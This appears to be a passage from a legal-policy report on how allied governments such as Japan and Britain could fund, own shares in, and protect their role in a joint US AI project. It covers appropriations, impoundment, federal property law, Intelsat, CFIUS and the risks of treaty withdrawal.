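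A paying partner can lose its place in a joint project, as Turkey did in the F-35 programme. Congress restricted funds for delivering the aircraft to Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2018). In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme because it had bought a Russian air-defence system. Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion. A joint AI agreement should therefore specify what happens to an expelled member's money, especially if the project has spent it on chips.

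### Conditions that Congress can attach

Congress can end an ally's role without repealing the agreement behind it. For example, a spending law could provide that "none of the funds" may pay for sending model weights abroad, which would leave officials no money to make the transfer. Congress could also put conditions on the role by requiring 30 days' notice before any transfer or by releasing American money only as allies paid their shares.

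The **Wolf Amendment**, the 2011 spending ban that also covered NASA, led to a dispute over whether Congress could use such a condition to restrict the White House science office's contacts with China. In *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) reasoned that Congress cannot use a spending condition to control a presidential power that it could not control directly.

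OLC conceded, however, that Congress may restrict how the government carries out an agreement it has already negotiated, as long as the restriction does not interfere with diplomacy itself. In OLC's example, Congress could refuse to fund a conference to help American businesses meet energy-efficiency targets, even if the targets came from an agreement with China. But it could not stop officials from preparing for new talks by studying how well the agreement had worked.

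Most of an allied AI project would fall on the same side of that line as the conference, because training models, running a shared data centre and sending weights to London all carry out an agreement. Even on OLC's view, Congress could probably refuse to fund any of them.

GAO takes a broader view of Congress's power than OLC does. In *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011), GAO concluded that breaking the ban had also violated the Antideficiency Act. GAO later testified that a ban makes no funds available for the forbidden activity, and that GAO applies a statute as written unless a court has held it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has confirmed that the Constitution limits spending conditions. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), it struck down one that cut off the salaries of three named employees. But the Court has never adopted OLC's rule about diplomacy.

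A spending condition is also harder for a president to veto than a separate bill. In 1989 Congress passed a resolution to restrict the technology that Japan could receive while developing its FS-X fighter with the United States. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. If Congress had put the same restrictions in the annual defence spending bill, Bush would have had to veto the whole bill to block them.

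### Can a president refuse to spend the money?

Conversely, Congress may fund an allied role and the president may withhold the money, which is called **impoundment**. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel an appropriation can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not approve the request in that time, the president must release the money. In a **pocket rescission**, the president sends the request so late in the financial year that the money expires before the 45 days end.

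President Trump used a pocket rescission in 2025 to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Humanitarian groups sued, and a district court ruled against the administration, but in September the Supreme Court voted six to three to let it keep withholding the money. The majority thought the Impoundment Control Act probably barred the groups from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act. It also gave weight to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. The Court never decided whether a pocket rescission is legal (Executive Watch, 2026, *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*).

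Trump used a pocket rescission again on September 25, 2026, five days before the financial year ended, this time mainly against domestic programmes. Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) put the total at $810 million. Freking's *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (2026) reported that GAO had told Congress the president may not withhold money past its expiry date. In October, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* reported that opponents were challenging the move in court. The centre opposes pocket rescissions, but its observation that no court has upheld one on the merits is consistent with the Supreme Court's 2025 order.

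Recipients have won some disputes over grants. On August 4, 2026, the full federal appeals court in Washington held that the Environmental Protection Agency had improperly ended a $20 billion programme of clean-energy grants. The court delayed the effect of its ruling so that the agency could appeal to the Supreme Court (Phillis, 2026, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*). The agency had already put the money in accounts at Citibank, and the recipients argued that the government could not take it back.

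Three days later, an appeals court ruled against a mass freeze of grants by the same agency and others, but held that courts could not force the agencies to pay out the grants (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). An American university working on a joint AI project might get a freeze lifted without getting its money. It could perhaps sue for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, but that court mainly awards damages and would be unlikely to restart the project.

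Standing funding does not fully solve the problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau won the 2024 case about its funding, but the Trump administration tried to cut off its money the following year. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge ruled the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional, after two other judges had reached similar decisions.

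An allied AI project would be especially vulnerable to impoundment, because the 2025 order favoured the president partly on foreign-affairs grounds. Japan would have little chance of getting an American court to order the money's release. The head of GAO can sue under the Impoundment Control Act, but has done so only once, in 1975, and that case ended without a ruling after the administration released the funds.

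Congress could leave a president less time to withhold the American share by ordering the Treasury to transfer it to the joint organisation soon after the appropriation becomes law. Japan could protect its own $20 billion by paying in yearly instalments, each conditional on the American payment. That would give Japan considerable influence even without a formal veto, but it would make it harder for the project to commit to chips and power plants that take years to build.

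## Can allied governments own part of the project?

Japan might ask to own part of the project instead of paying for it in instalments. Existing law lets an allied government buy shares in a private contractor, under security rules that get stricter as its shares give it more control. A federal department would need an act of Congress to set up a joint company with an ally. A federal agency has no shares to sell, so if one ran the project, an ally could own only particular assets, such as patents or a copy of the model weights. The president would need a statute or a treaty to transfer most of these assets.

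Shares carry **economic rights**, which entitle the owner to part of the profits, and **voting rights**, which let the owner help choose directors and approve major decisions. Companies can sell one without the other, and American law is much less strict about foreign governments holding economic rights than voting rights.

### Assets the United States already owns

The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress the power to "dispose of" federal property. A president acting alone has no such general power, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Sioux Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1942). In 1875 and 1876, President Grant reserved land along the Missouri River for the Sioux. Later presidents took the land back, and the tribe sought compensation for about 5.5 million acres. The Court denied the claim because, although long practice allowed presidents to set land aside for the tribe's use,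 Congress had never let them give away a lasting interest in it.

The Property Clause covers more than land. Justia's *Property and Territory Powers of Congress* describes cases that applied it to leases of lead mines and to electricity from a federal dam. No court has ruled on model weights, but weights that the government paid for and keeps secret are probably federal property too.

Giving Japan a copy of the model is a harder case, because the United States would keep the original. An energy secretary might argue that sharing a copy does not dispose of federal property. That argument is reasonable for a temporary licence that the department can cancel, but weak for a permanent right to use or sell the model, since weights are valuable largely because few people have them. Congress's general law on disposing of federal property, the 1949 act that the Supreme Court described in *Valley Forge*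 (1982), lets agencies dispose of surplus property, but a model that the project still uses is hardly surplus.

Patents are easier to share. Federal law lets agencies license inventions they own and allows research contracts to reserve rights the United States needs to meet its obligations to other countries. If American and Japanese government scientists make an invention together, both governments can own the patent from the start. Each co-owner of an American patent may normally use the invention without the other's permission, so Japan could use it but could not block American use. Giving an ally a fixed share of the income from inventions that the United States owns alone would probably require a new statute. Federal laboratories may keep most of their licence income, but existing law makes them share it with the inventors and limits how they spend the rest.

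A treaty can also transfer federal property. Sixty members of the House sued to stop President Carter from handing over the Panama Canal without a vote in their chamber. The D.C. Circuit rejected their claim in *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), with one judge dissenting. The court noted that the Property Clause gives Congress power over federal property but does not state that the power is exclusive, and that the framers had rejected a proposal to require the House's consent to cede territory. The Supreme Court had called Congress's power exclusive in the Sioux case, but that dispute involved a president acting without the Senate.

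On this reasoning, a treaty could give Japan title to a copy of the weights but could not appropriate money. The House might still insist on a vote. After the canal treaty, Congress barred anyone from disposing of American property in Panama except under a law it had enacted, according to the U.S. Code's *Public Property*.

Supporters of presidential power could cite the September 1940 deal in which Franklin Roosevelt used an executive agreement to give Britain fifty old destroyers in return for leases on naval and air bases. His attorney general, Robert Jackson, later wrote the influential opinion in *Youngstown*. In *Acquisition of Naval and Air Bases in Exchange for Over-Age Destroyers*, Jackson (1940) relied partly on an 1883 statute that recognised the president's power to direct sales of naval ships. Critics thought his reading of the statutes "tortured", according to the Council on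 Foreign Relations' *The Destroyers-for-Bases Deal*.

Even if Jackson was right, the deal is a poor precedent for joint ownership of an AI model. The Navy had to certify that it did not need the ships, and no official could honestly certify that the project does not need its best model. Jackson also stressed that the deal committed the United States to no future action, whereas a co-owner would expect access to improved versions for years.

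### A company set up with allies

Forming a new company would let each government buy shares instead of dividing up federal assets. But the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 allows an agency to "establish or acquire" a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises it (U.S. Code, *Establishing and acquiring corporations*).

The executive branch now reads that rule strictly. Congress had told the Commerce Department to establish a national centre for chip research, and the department wanted a private non-profit company to run it. The department picked five people to choose the trustees, then gave the trustees a 249-page guide with a draft charter and bylaws. The trustees incorporated the company, Natcast, in 2023, and the department later agreed to provide up to $7.4 billion.

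The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) concluded that the Commerce Department had established Natcast, using private people as proxies. Congress had authorised a "public private-sector consortium" and broad contracting powers, but the office did not consider either specific enough to permit creating a company. It had earlier advised informally that the arrangement was probably lawful, so a future administration could change course again. Until then, the Energy Department would have to assume that it needs a statute to create such a company.

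Asking Japan to file the incorporation papers would probably not solve the problem. If the department chose the directors, drafted the charter and supplied most of the money, the company would count as the department's creation under OLC's reasoning. The department would be safer contracting with a company that investors had formed for their own purposes. OLC approved such an arrangement in 2000, an earnings-sharing agreement between NASA and a company that wanted high-definition images for its own commercial use.

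The Natcast opinion also found that the department may separately violate the 1945 act if it keeps significant control of the company, but that if it gives up control, the company may be exercising federal power that the department cannot hand over. Congress can solve the first problem by authorising the company. The risk of the second depends on what the company does, and is much lower if the company runs its own computers than if it decides which of its competitors may train a model.

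The founding statute would also have to settle who chooses the directors. If the United States permanently appointed most of them, *Lebron* suggests that the company would have to respect constitutional rights, as the government must, and opponents could argue that its directors, including the allied ones, were federal officers. If private shareholders and allies chose most of them, the company would look private, but the United States could be outvoted on its own project.

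### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

Congress avoided much of this difficulty when it helped create a worldwide satellite network. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 set up Comsat, a private company, to build the network with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of its shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed only three of its fifteen directors, and Congress declared that the company was not a government agency. Congress also limited foreigners to a fifth of the shares that the communications companies did not own.

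Allied countries took their shares in a separate body, Intelsat, which the United States joined by executive agreement, relying on the 1962 act. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the arrangement worked. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they received communications, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data. Their companies could win work in proportion to the national investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

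| | Interim agreements of 1964 | Definitive agreements of 1971, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the satellites | The members jointly, in proportion to their contributions | Intelsat, in which members held investment shares |
| American share of the votes | 60.1 percent at first, with a floor of 50.5 percent | No more than 40 percent |
| Who managed the system | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |

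Each member's votes depended on its estimated use of the system, which favoured the United States. Long domestic calls, for example to Hawaii, counted towards its total. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. If the members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent, which stopped the Europeans from blocking a decision indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

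The United States accepted these generous early terms knowing that it would have to renegotiate them. From 1973 it could hold no more than 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the system. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables weakened the case for a shared system.

Intelsat is good evidence that Congress can authorise an American company to own a strategic technology jointly with foreign governments. Intelsat also avoided the Property Clause, because Comsat, its American member, raised about $200 million from investors and the members paid for new satellites instead of dividing up government ones. An AI project that began with a model from a federal laboratory would not avoid the clause in this way.

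The comparison with Intelsat is weaker for security. Intelsat's members shared technical data freely, while military forces built separate satellite systems. Forethought accepts that advanced AI has higher stakes and more important military uses, but argues that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. That dependence might give allies enough bargaining power to win shares, but it would not relax the secrecy rules for a model useful to both civilians and soldiers.

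### Ten percent of a private contractor

Suppose an American company worth $200 billion trains models for the Energy Department, and Japan offers $20 billion for a tenth of it. Japan could take non-voting shares with no board seat, or voting shares with the right to choose a director. Japan would receive $500 million either way if the company distributed $5 billion in profits, but the two offers would face different security rules.

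The **Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States** (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The president can block a deal or order the investor to sell. CFIUS may review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Control can come from a contract or a special share as well as from a majority of the votes.

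Since 2018 CFIUS has also been able to review some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technologies, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so if the stake gives the investor a board seat, access to certain technical information or some other role in the company's decisions about those matters. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are exempt from reviews of these smaller stakes. Japan has not been on the list of exempt countries.

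If the contractor handles classified information, it must also satisfy the rules on **foreign ownership, control or influence** (FOCI). These can require safeguards once a foreign interest reaches 5 percent, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The lightest safeguard is a board resolution, in which the directors formally confirm that the investor will not get access to classified information. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, guidance from the Pentagon agency that supervises cleared contractors, gives the example of a British investor who owns 10 percent of the voting stock but cannot appoint a director, a case in which a board resolution may be enough.

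A foreign investor's board seat usually requires a **security control agreement**. Under the agreement, the company faces no extra limits on the classified information it can receive, according to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*. But under Department of Energy definitions, the foreign owner keeps a voice in managing the business through its director and may not see classified or controlled information.

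| | 10 percent, non-voting, no board seat | 10 percent, voting, with a board seat |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's part of a $5 billion distribution | $500 million | $500 million |
| Influence over the company | Little, unless a contract adds rights | One director and a tenth of the shareholder votes |
| CFIUS | Usually no power to review if Japan gets no sensitive information or role in decisions | Can review if the company handles critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data |
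| Safeguard for classified work | Usually a board resolution | Usually a security control agreement |
| Classified information for Japan | None | None through the director |

Japan's director could therefore vote on building a data centre but might have to leave the room when the board discussed a classified test. An ally that mainly wants income should take the non-voting shares. The board seat would do little to help an ally judge the safety of a secret military model, and the ally would also need permission under the disclosure rules.

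An allied government's right to block model releases would matter more than the size of its stake. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could treat that veto as control, and the contractor would need stronger safeguards. Even when foreign influence does not come from share ownership, the Code of Federal Regulations allows measures such as giving independent directors specific oversight duties or forming a special security committee.

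If Japan actually controlled the contractor, the U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government* would also bar the company from some contracts. It covers Defense Department contracts, and Energy Department contracts under a national security programme, if the work requires certain highly protected information, including top secret information and Restricted Data. The ban would not cover an unclassified civilian model.

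The responsible secretary can waive the ban without a vote in Congress by finding that a waiver is essential to national security. A separate waiver for environmental clean-up would be little use to an AI project. To use the national-security waiver, the secretary would have to explain why a company under foreign control was essential. It would usually be simpler to give the classified work to another contractor and let allies invest in the contractor doing the civilian work.

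### What the government's own stakes could offer allies

The federal government has recently taken economic rights in one company and control rights in another. In 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes the $8.9 billion stake as effectively converting Intel's federal grant into equity. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

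IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) notes that the US government demanded a "golden share" in US Steel before approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel. The share pays no profits, but it lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. An AI contractor could in theory give Japan a golden share with a veto over model releases. Because of that veto, CFIUS and the contractor rules could treat this tiny investment more severely than a tenth of the company's non-voting shares.

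The legal basis for federal stakes in companies is disputed. Congress has expressly let a few agencies buy shares, including the Small Business Administration. The Trump administration relies on more general laws, including the Defense Production Act, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. Peter Harrell, quoted in the LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, thinks the government has "colorable" authority, meaning a plausible legal argument. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) argues that the Intel deal had no basis in law and reports that Representative Warren Davidson has introduced a bill to provide one.

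This dispute matters to allies because shares that the government buys become federal property. Even if the Commerce Department lawfully acquired a fifth of an AI company, it would still need authority to give half of those shares to Japan. A statute that let the department buy shares to support American industry would be a weak legal basis for giving them away.

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a Senate bill sponsored by Senator Sanders, would create a much larger public stake by making certain AI companies transfer 50 percent of their equity to a federal fund under a seven-member commission. The government would get votes and board seats, and the fund would make payments to the public. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the bill covers data centres and robotics as well as AI developers, and so would reach Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX.

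The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, bases its objection on the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Supporters could answer that the transfer is a tax, which courts rarely treat as a taking. However, the companies would pay in voting shares, giving the government partial control of their businesses. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate raisin growers for taking part of their crop. The companies would have a strong case for applying the same rule to shares.

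The bill could also hurt allies that had already invested. If a company issued enough new shares to give the fund half of the total, Japan's 10 percent stake would shrink to 5 percent. Congress could let the fund sell some of its shares to allied governments, but the legal title to those shares could be challenged.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed an **open global investment** model, which needs no federal ownership. One or more private companies develop advanced AI, and people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government still regulates the companies and can stop dangerous products. It also promises not to nationalise them, force foreign investors to sell or impose special punitive taxes.

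Bostrom separates profits from votes by using several classes of share. In his illustration, each class A share carries one vote and each class C share carries 1,000, but all receive the same profit. If a company had 900 million class A shares and one million class C shares, the class A owners would get 99.9 percent of the profits but only 47 percent of the votes. The United States could use such a company to sell nearly all the economic benefit abroad while Americans kept control through the class C shares.

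The model's main practical advantage is that it resembles existing practice. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have invested in leading American AI companies without a treaty or a new federal agency. Share ownership also relies on familiar company law, which Bostrom thinks may be more robust than an institution invented for AI.

He argues that the model could also be fairer. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, he estimates that global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. But he is comparing the model with a purely national project. A joint project that paid allied governments a share to spend on their citizens might spread the benefits more widely than a stock market does.

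Bostrom concedes that wealth would determine influence, and that people in poor countries would have very little. Rivals such as China might also keep building their own systems even if they owned shares. For an allied government, the larger weakness of owning shares is that shareholders control the company but not the country that regulates it. A stake in Anthropic would not have exempted Japan from the June 2026 export controls, which applied to foreigners whether or not they owned shares.

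CFIUS and the contractor rules would also make it hard for allied governments to hold large voting stakes. Bostrom suggests that a single country might own as much as 20 percent, but a government with that large a stake in a company with classified federal contracts could expect a security review and strict limits on what its representative on the board could see. He would give investors some physical protection by spreading data centres across several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. Under current rules, many of the chips for those data centres would need an American export licence.

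## Could a later president or Congress take the allied role back?

A later president or Congress could take back almost any allied role, often within a year. Congress can override the treaty or statute that created the role, and presidents claim the power to leave international agreements without asking Congress. An ally that sued in an American court would have little chance of recovering its role, so its best protection is an arrangement that makes reversal slow or expensive.

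### What Congress can undo

A self-executing treaty ranks equally with a statute, so the newer one controls if they conflict. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), merchants sued to recover the duty they had paid on Dominican sugar. A treaty promised goods from the Dominican Republic the same tariffs as other countries' goods, and Hawaiian sugar entered the United States free. The Supreme Court held that even if the treaty covered the merchants' sugar, a later tariff statute would prevail. The Court added that a dissatisfied foreign government could complain to the president.

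If a treaty gave Britain a veto over model releases and Congress later ordered releases without British consent, the energy secretary would have to obey Congress. The United States would still be violating the treaty under international law. In 1946, the McMahon Act had a similar effect on the wartime atomic agreements.

Congress does have to be clear when it means to override an international agreement. In 1987 it passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's US offices, including its mission to the United Nations in New York. A federal judge ruled the next year that the law did not apply to the mission, because Congress had not clearly said it was overriding the agreement under which the United States hosts the UN. A vague spending condition might likewise leave an allied role intact.

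The founding statute could not forbid its own repeal, because one Congress cannot limit the legislative power of the next. A clause requiring British consent to any amendment would have no legal force against a later act. An ally gets more protection from the ordinary difficulty of passing a law. If a president who supports the allied role vetoes a repeal, just over a third of either house can sustain the veto.

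### What a president can undo

The Constitution explains how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. Nineteenth-century presidents usually ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) dates the first withdrawal by a president alone to 1899, when the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland. Withdrawal by the president alone became the normal practice during the twentieth century.

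After President Carter announced that he would end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress challenged the decision in court. A district court ruled for them and an appeals court ruled for Carter. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called the dispute a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case premature, because Congress had taken no formal step to oppose the president.

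The executive branch later claimed that Congress could not interfere with a president's withdrawal from a treaty, even by statute. The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Congress required 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of withdrawal, but in May 2020 the Trump administration refused to wait. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) defended that decision on the grounds that leaving a treaty is an act of diplomacy, which belongs to the president alone.

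The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2018 that a president could leave NAFTA without new legislation, although Congress had approved the agreement by statute. The office noted that Congress had set no limits on withdrawal, according to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*.

In section 1250A of the defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress barred the president from suspending or leaving the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The section also bars spending on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to congressional committees. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, was one of its lead sponsors (Al-Monitor, *Can Trump pull US out of NATO*, 2026).

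Defenders of the statute argue that a president who defied it would be in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. *Zivotofsky*, which concerned the power to recognize foreign governments, is the only foreign affairs case in which the Supreme Court has sided with a president in that category. Defenders also think the Senate's role in joining a treaty implies some role for the legislature in leaving it.

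The executive branch can reply that presidents can dismiss senior officials alone, even though the Senate helps appoint them. *Slaughter* strengthens that argument. Government lawyers could also point out that no earlier statute had forbidden withdrawal from a treaty. In *Zivotofsky*, the Court gave weight to a similar absence of statutes contradicting presidents on recognition.

In a July discussion summarised in Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), academics, litigators and former government lawyers considered OLC's claim of exclusive power untenable. They noted that the Biden administration chose not to question the NATO statute's constitutionality when Congress passed it, which could weaken a later claim that the statute is invalid. The statute's defenders seem to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question.

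An AI statute could copy the NATO restriction. Writing the ally's role into American law, instead of leaving it only in the treaty, would also help. The Congressional Research Service notes that leaving NATO would not automatically repeal the American laws that refer to it. A statutory requirement for British consent before certain releases could therefore survive a president's withdrawal from the treaty, as long as Congress had not tied it to membership.

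A president could also stop cooperating without formally leaving. One participant in the Brookings discussion reported that European governments worry more about the United States withholding key appointments or blocking NATO decisions than about a formal exit. In an AI project, the United States could leave its board seat empty so that the board could not meet, or restrict access to a model as it did with Fable and Mythos.

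### The withdrawals of 2026

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered departments to begin leaving 66 international bodies. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists security bodies among them, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and a European centre for countering hybrid threats. But in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), Galbraith points out that most of the 66 are informal groups or parts of the United Nations, not separate treaties or organisations.

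The UN climate convention is the most relevant case on the list because the Senate approved it in 1992. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on February 27, 2026, effective a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). A lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told AFP that a president acting alone cannot lawfully withdraw from such a treaty.

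A condition set by Congress may do little to restrain a later president, as the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization shows. When Congress approved membership by joint resolution in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the US paid its outstanding dues. The Trump administration gave notice and declared the withdrawal complete on January 22, 2026, without paying $278 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. The State Department denied that withdrawal required payment, but NPR's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026) found that this contradicted the resolution's text.

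Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown law professor who directs a WHO-affiliated centre, called the US exit from the WHO unlawful. Fortune's *United States fully withdraws from WHO, United Nations health agency* (2026) reports that he also argued it needed an act of Congress. But he told NPR that nothing was stopping the president, because no case was pending and Congress was not acting. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that in May WHO members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues remained unpaid. They still treated the United States as a member, but that did not get the dues paid or bring American officials back.

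A later president may be able to rejoin an agreement quickly. President Biden reversed the first attempt to leave the WHO on his first day in office. Galbraith argues that a future president could rejoin the climate convention using the Senate's original consent, though nobody has tested this. An allied AI role could therefore return after an election, but an ally could hardly rely on that when planning a data centre.

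### Could an ally enforce its role?

If a new president shut Britain out of the project, a court applying *Medellín* would not enforce a role that rested only on a treaty that was not self-executing. To sue, Britain would also need a waiver of **sovereign immunity**, the rule that nobody can sue the US government without its consent.

In 1999, Germany asked the Supreme Court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, after the International Court of Justice had called for a delay. In *Federal Republic of Germany v. United States*, the Supreme Court refused to intervene, partly because the United States did not appear to have waived its immunity from suit. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. A statute founding the AI project could help member governments avoid this obstacle by expressly allowing them to sue.

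A court might still treat the dispute as a political question, as four justices did in *Goldwater*. That is less likely if the president has disobeyed a statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), an earlier stage of the passport dispute, the Supreme Court held that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges. According to PISM's *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, there is a substantial possibility that a court would now decide a NATO case on the merits.

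Whoever sues must also have **standing**, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Britain might meet that test if it had paid for computing time it could no longer use. American plaintiffs could also defend the ally's role. In a case about NATO, participants in the Brookings discussion suggested, the plaintiffs could be Americans employed directly by the alliance, perhaps fewer than 100 people, or companies that hold contracts with it. They doubted that large defence contractors would want to sue the administration. AI companies that depend on export licences might be just as reluctant.

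Individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue a president for ignoring Congress. A whole chamber has a better chance if it authorises the suit. In 2020, a federal appeals court let the House sue over border wall spending, though the Supreme Court vacated the ruling after the dispute had ended. An early version of the NATO statute provided for such suits, but Congress dropped the language. Lawfare argues that either chamber could still authorise a suit on its own.

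An ally has more options under international law if the agreement is binding. It can demand compensation, and after a serious breach it can suspend its own obligations. It can also go to the International Court of Justice or an arbitration panel if the United States has agreed to let that body decide. But the United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in 1986, during a case brought by Nicaragua. In 2005, after losing the case that led to *Medellín*, it left the protocol that had let the court hear consular disputes. The UN Security Council may enforce the court's judgments, but the United States can veto any such action. None of these remedies applies if the United States leaves lawfully after giving the notice the agreement requires.

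### Who could attack the arrangement in court?

An American company that lost money because of an allied decision would find it easier to sue than the ally would. If a joint board blocked the release of a private model, the developer could show an obvious injury and argue that Congress had given away federal power or that the board's members lacked valid appointments.

The plaintiff would also need an argument that a court would rule on. A developer could probably get a ruling on whether the board had the power to block its model. It would be less likely to get one on whether the whole agreement should have been a treaty, because a court dismissed that challenge to NAFTA as a political question.

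If allies had a role only in models that the government owned, perhaps nobody could challenge that role in court, because a decision to keep a federal model secret would rarely injure a particular person. A state might have standing, though, if the agreement displaced one of its AI laws, and a chamber of Congress might sue if the president spent money on the project that Congress had not appropriated.

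A hostile administration could also decline to defend the arrangement in court. In 2011, the Obama administration stopped defending the law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and the House hired its own lawyers to defend it. Without the administration's defense, a company challenging an allied veto might face no serious opponent unless Congress or the ally joined the case.

### Devices that raise the cost

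**Contracts that yield damages.** During the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones. They promised that the buyers could count the failed institutions' net losses as an asset, called goodwill, toward capital requirements. Congress largely ended this practice in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three institutions that later sued.

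In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. Congress remained free to change the law, but the government had accepted the financial risk of a change. Four justices reasoned that paying damages would not stop the government from using its sovereign power, so they did not apply the rule that a government gives up such power only in unmistakable terms.

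Japan could use the same idea for its $20 billion contribution. A contract could require the United States to refund unused money, plus a fixed sum, if a change in law or policy ended Japan's access to the model. Congress should authorise the contract and cap the payment, because of the limits on open-ended promises. The contract should also be separate from the treaty, since the Court of Federal Claims generally cannot hear claims that depend on a treaty.

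Damages would not restore Japan's access and could take years to arrive. Glendale Federal, a plaintiff in *Winstar*, won a final award of about $381 million in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law. *Purchasing the Right to Govern* criticises *Winstar* for creating a presumption that the government pays when it changes a policy reflected in an agreement. That concern would be stronger for AI, because a large enough penalty could discourage Congress from stopping a dangerous project. A refund of unspent contributions would be easier to justify than a punitive sum.

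One administration may also be limited in what it can promise on behalf of the next. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of the United States to Enter Settlements* quotes an appeals court's view that these limits may depend on the type of discretion involved and how long the promise restricts it. A five-year commitment of computing time would be much safer legally than a promise never to use a model in war.

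**Binding arbitration.** An ally could ask independent arbitrators to decide whether the United States had broken the agreement. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutional Limitations on Federal Government Participation in Binding Arbitration* (1995) concluded that neither the Appointments Clause nor any other constitutional rule generally forbids this, but warned of substantial limits in specific cases. The opinion is good authority for letting arbitrators decide how much the United States owes Japan, but letting them decide whether the Pentagon may use a model would be much riskier.

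Arbitration helped Iran recover money from a hostile US government, but it took more than three decades, and Iran never received the American weapons it had paid for. Iran had made the payments before its 1979 revolution. It took its claim to the tribunal created after the hostage crisis, and the United States settled in 2016 for $1.7 billion, including interest.

The NATO and climate treaties require a year's notice of withdrawal, and Open Skies required six months. Between them, the two Trump administrations gave the Open Skies members and the WHO the required notice, but each disregarded conditions Congress had set.

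A year's notice gives an ally time to find other computers and opponents of withdrawal time to sue, but it does not guarantee cooperation in the meantime. The January 2026 memorandum, for example, required agencies to take immediate steps to withdraw. AI can also change a lot in a year.

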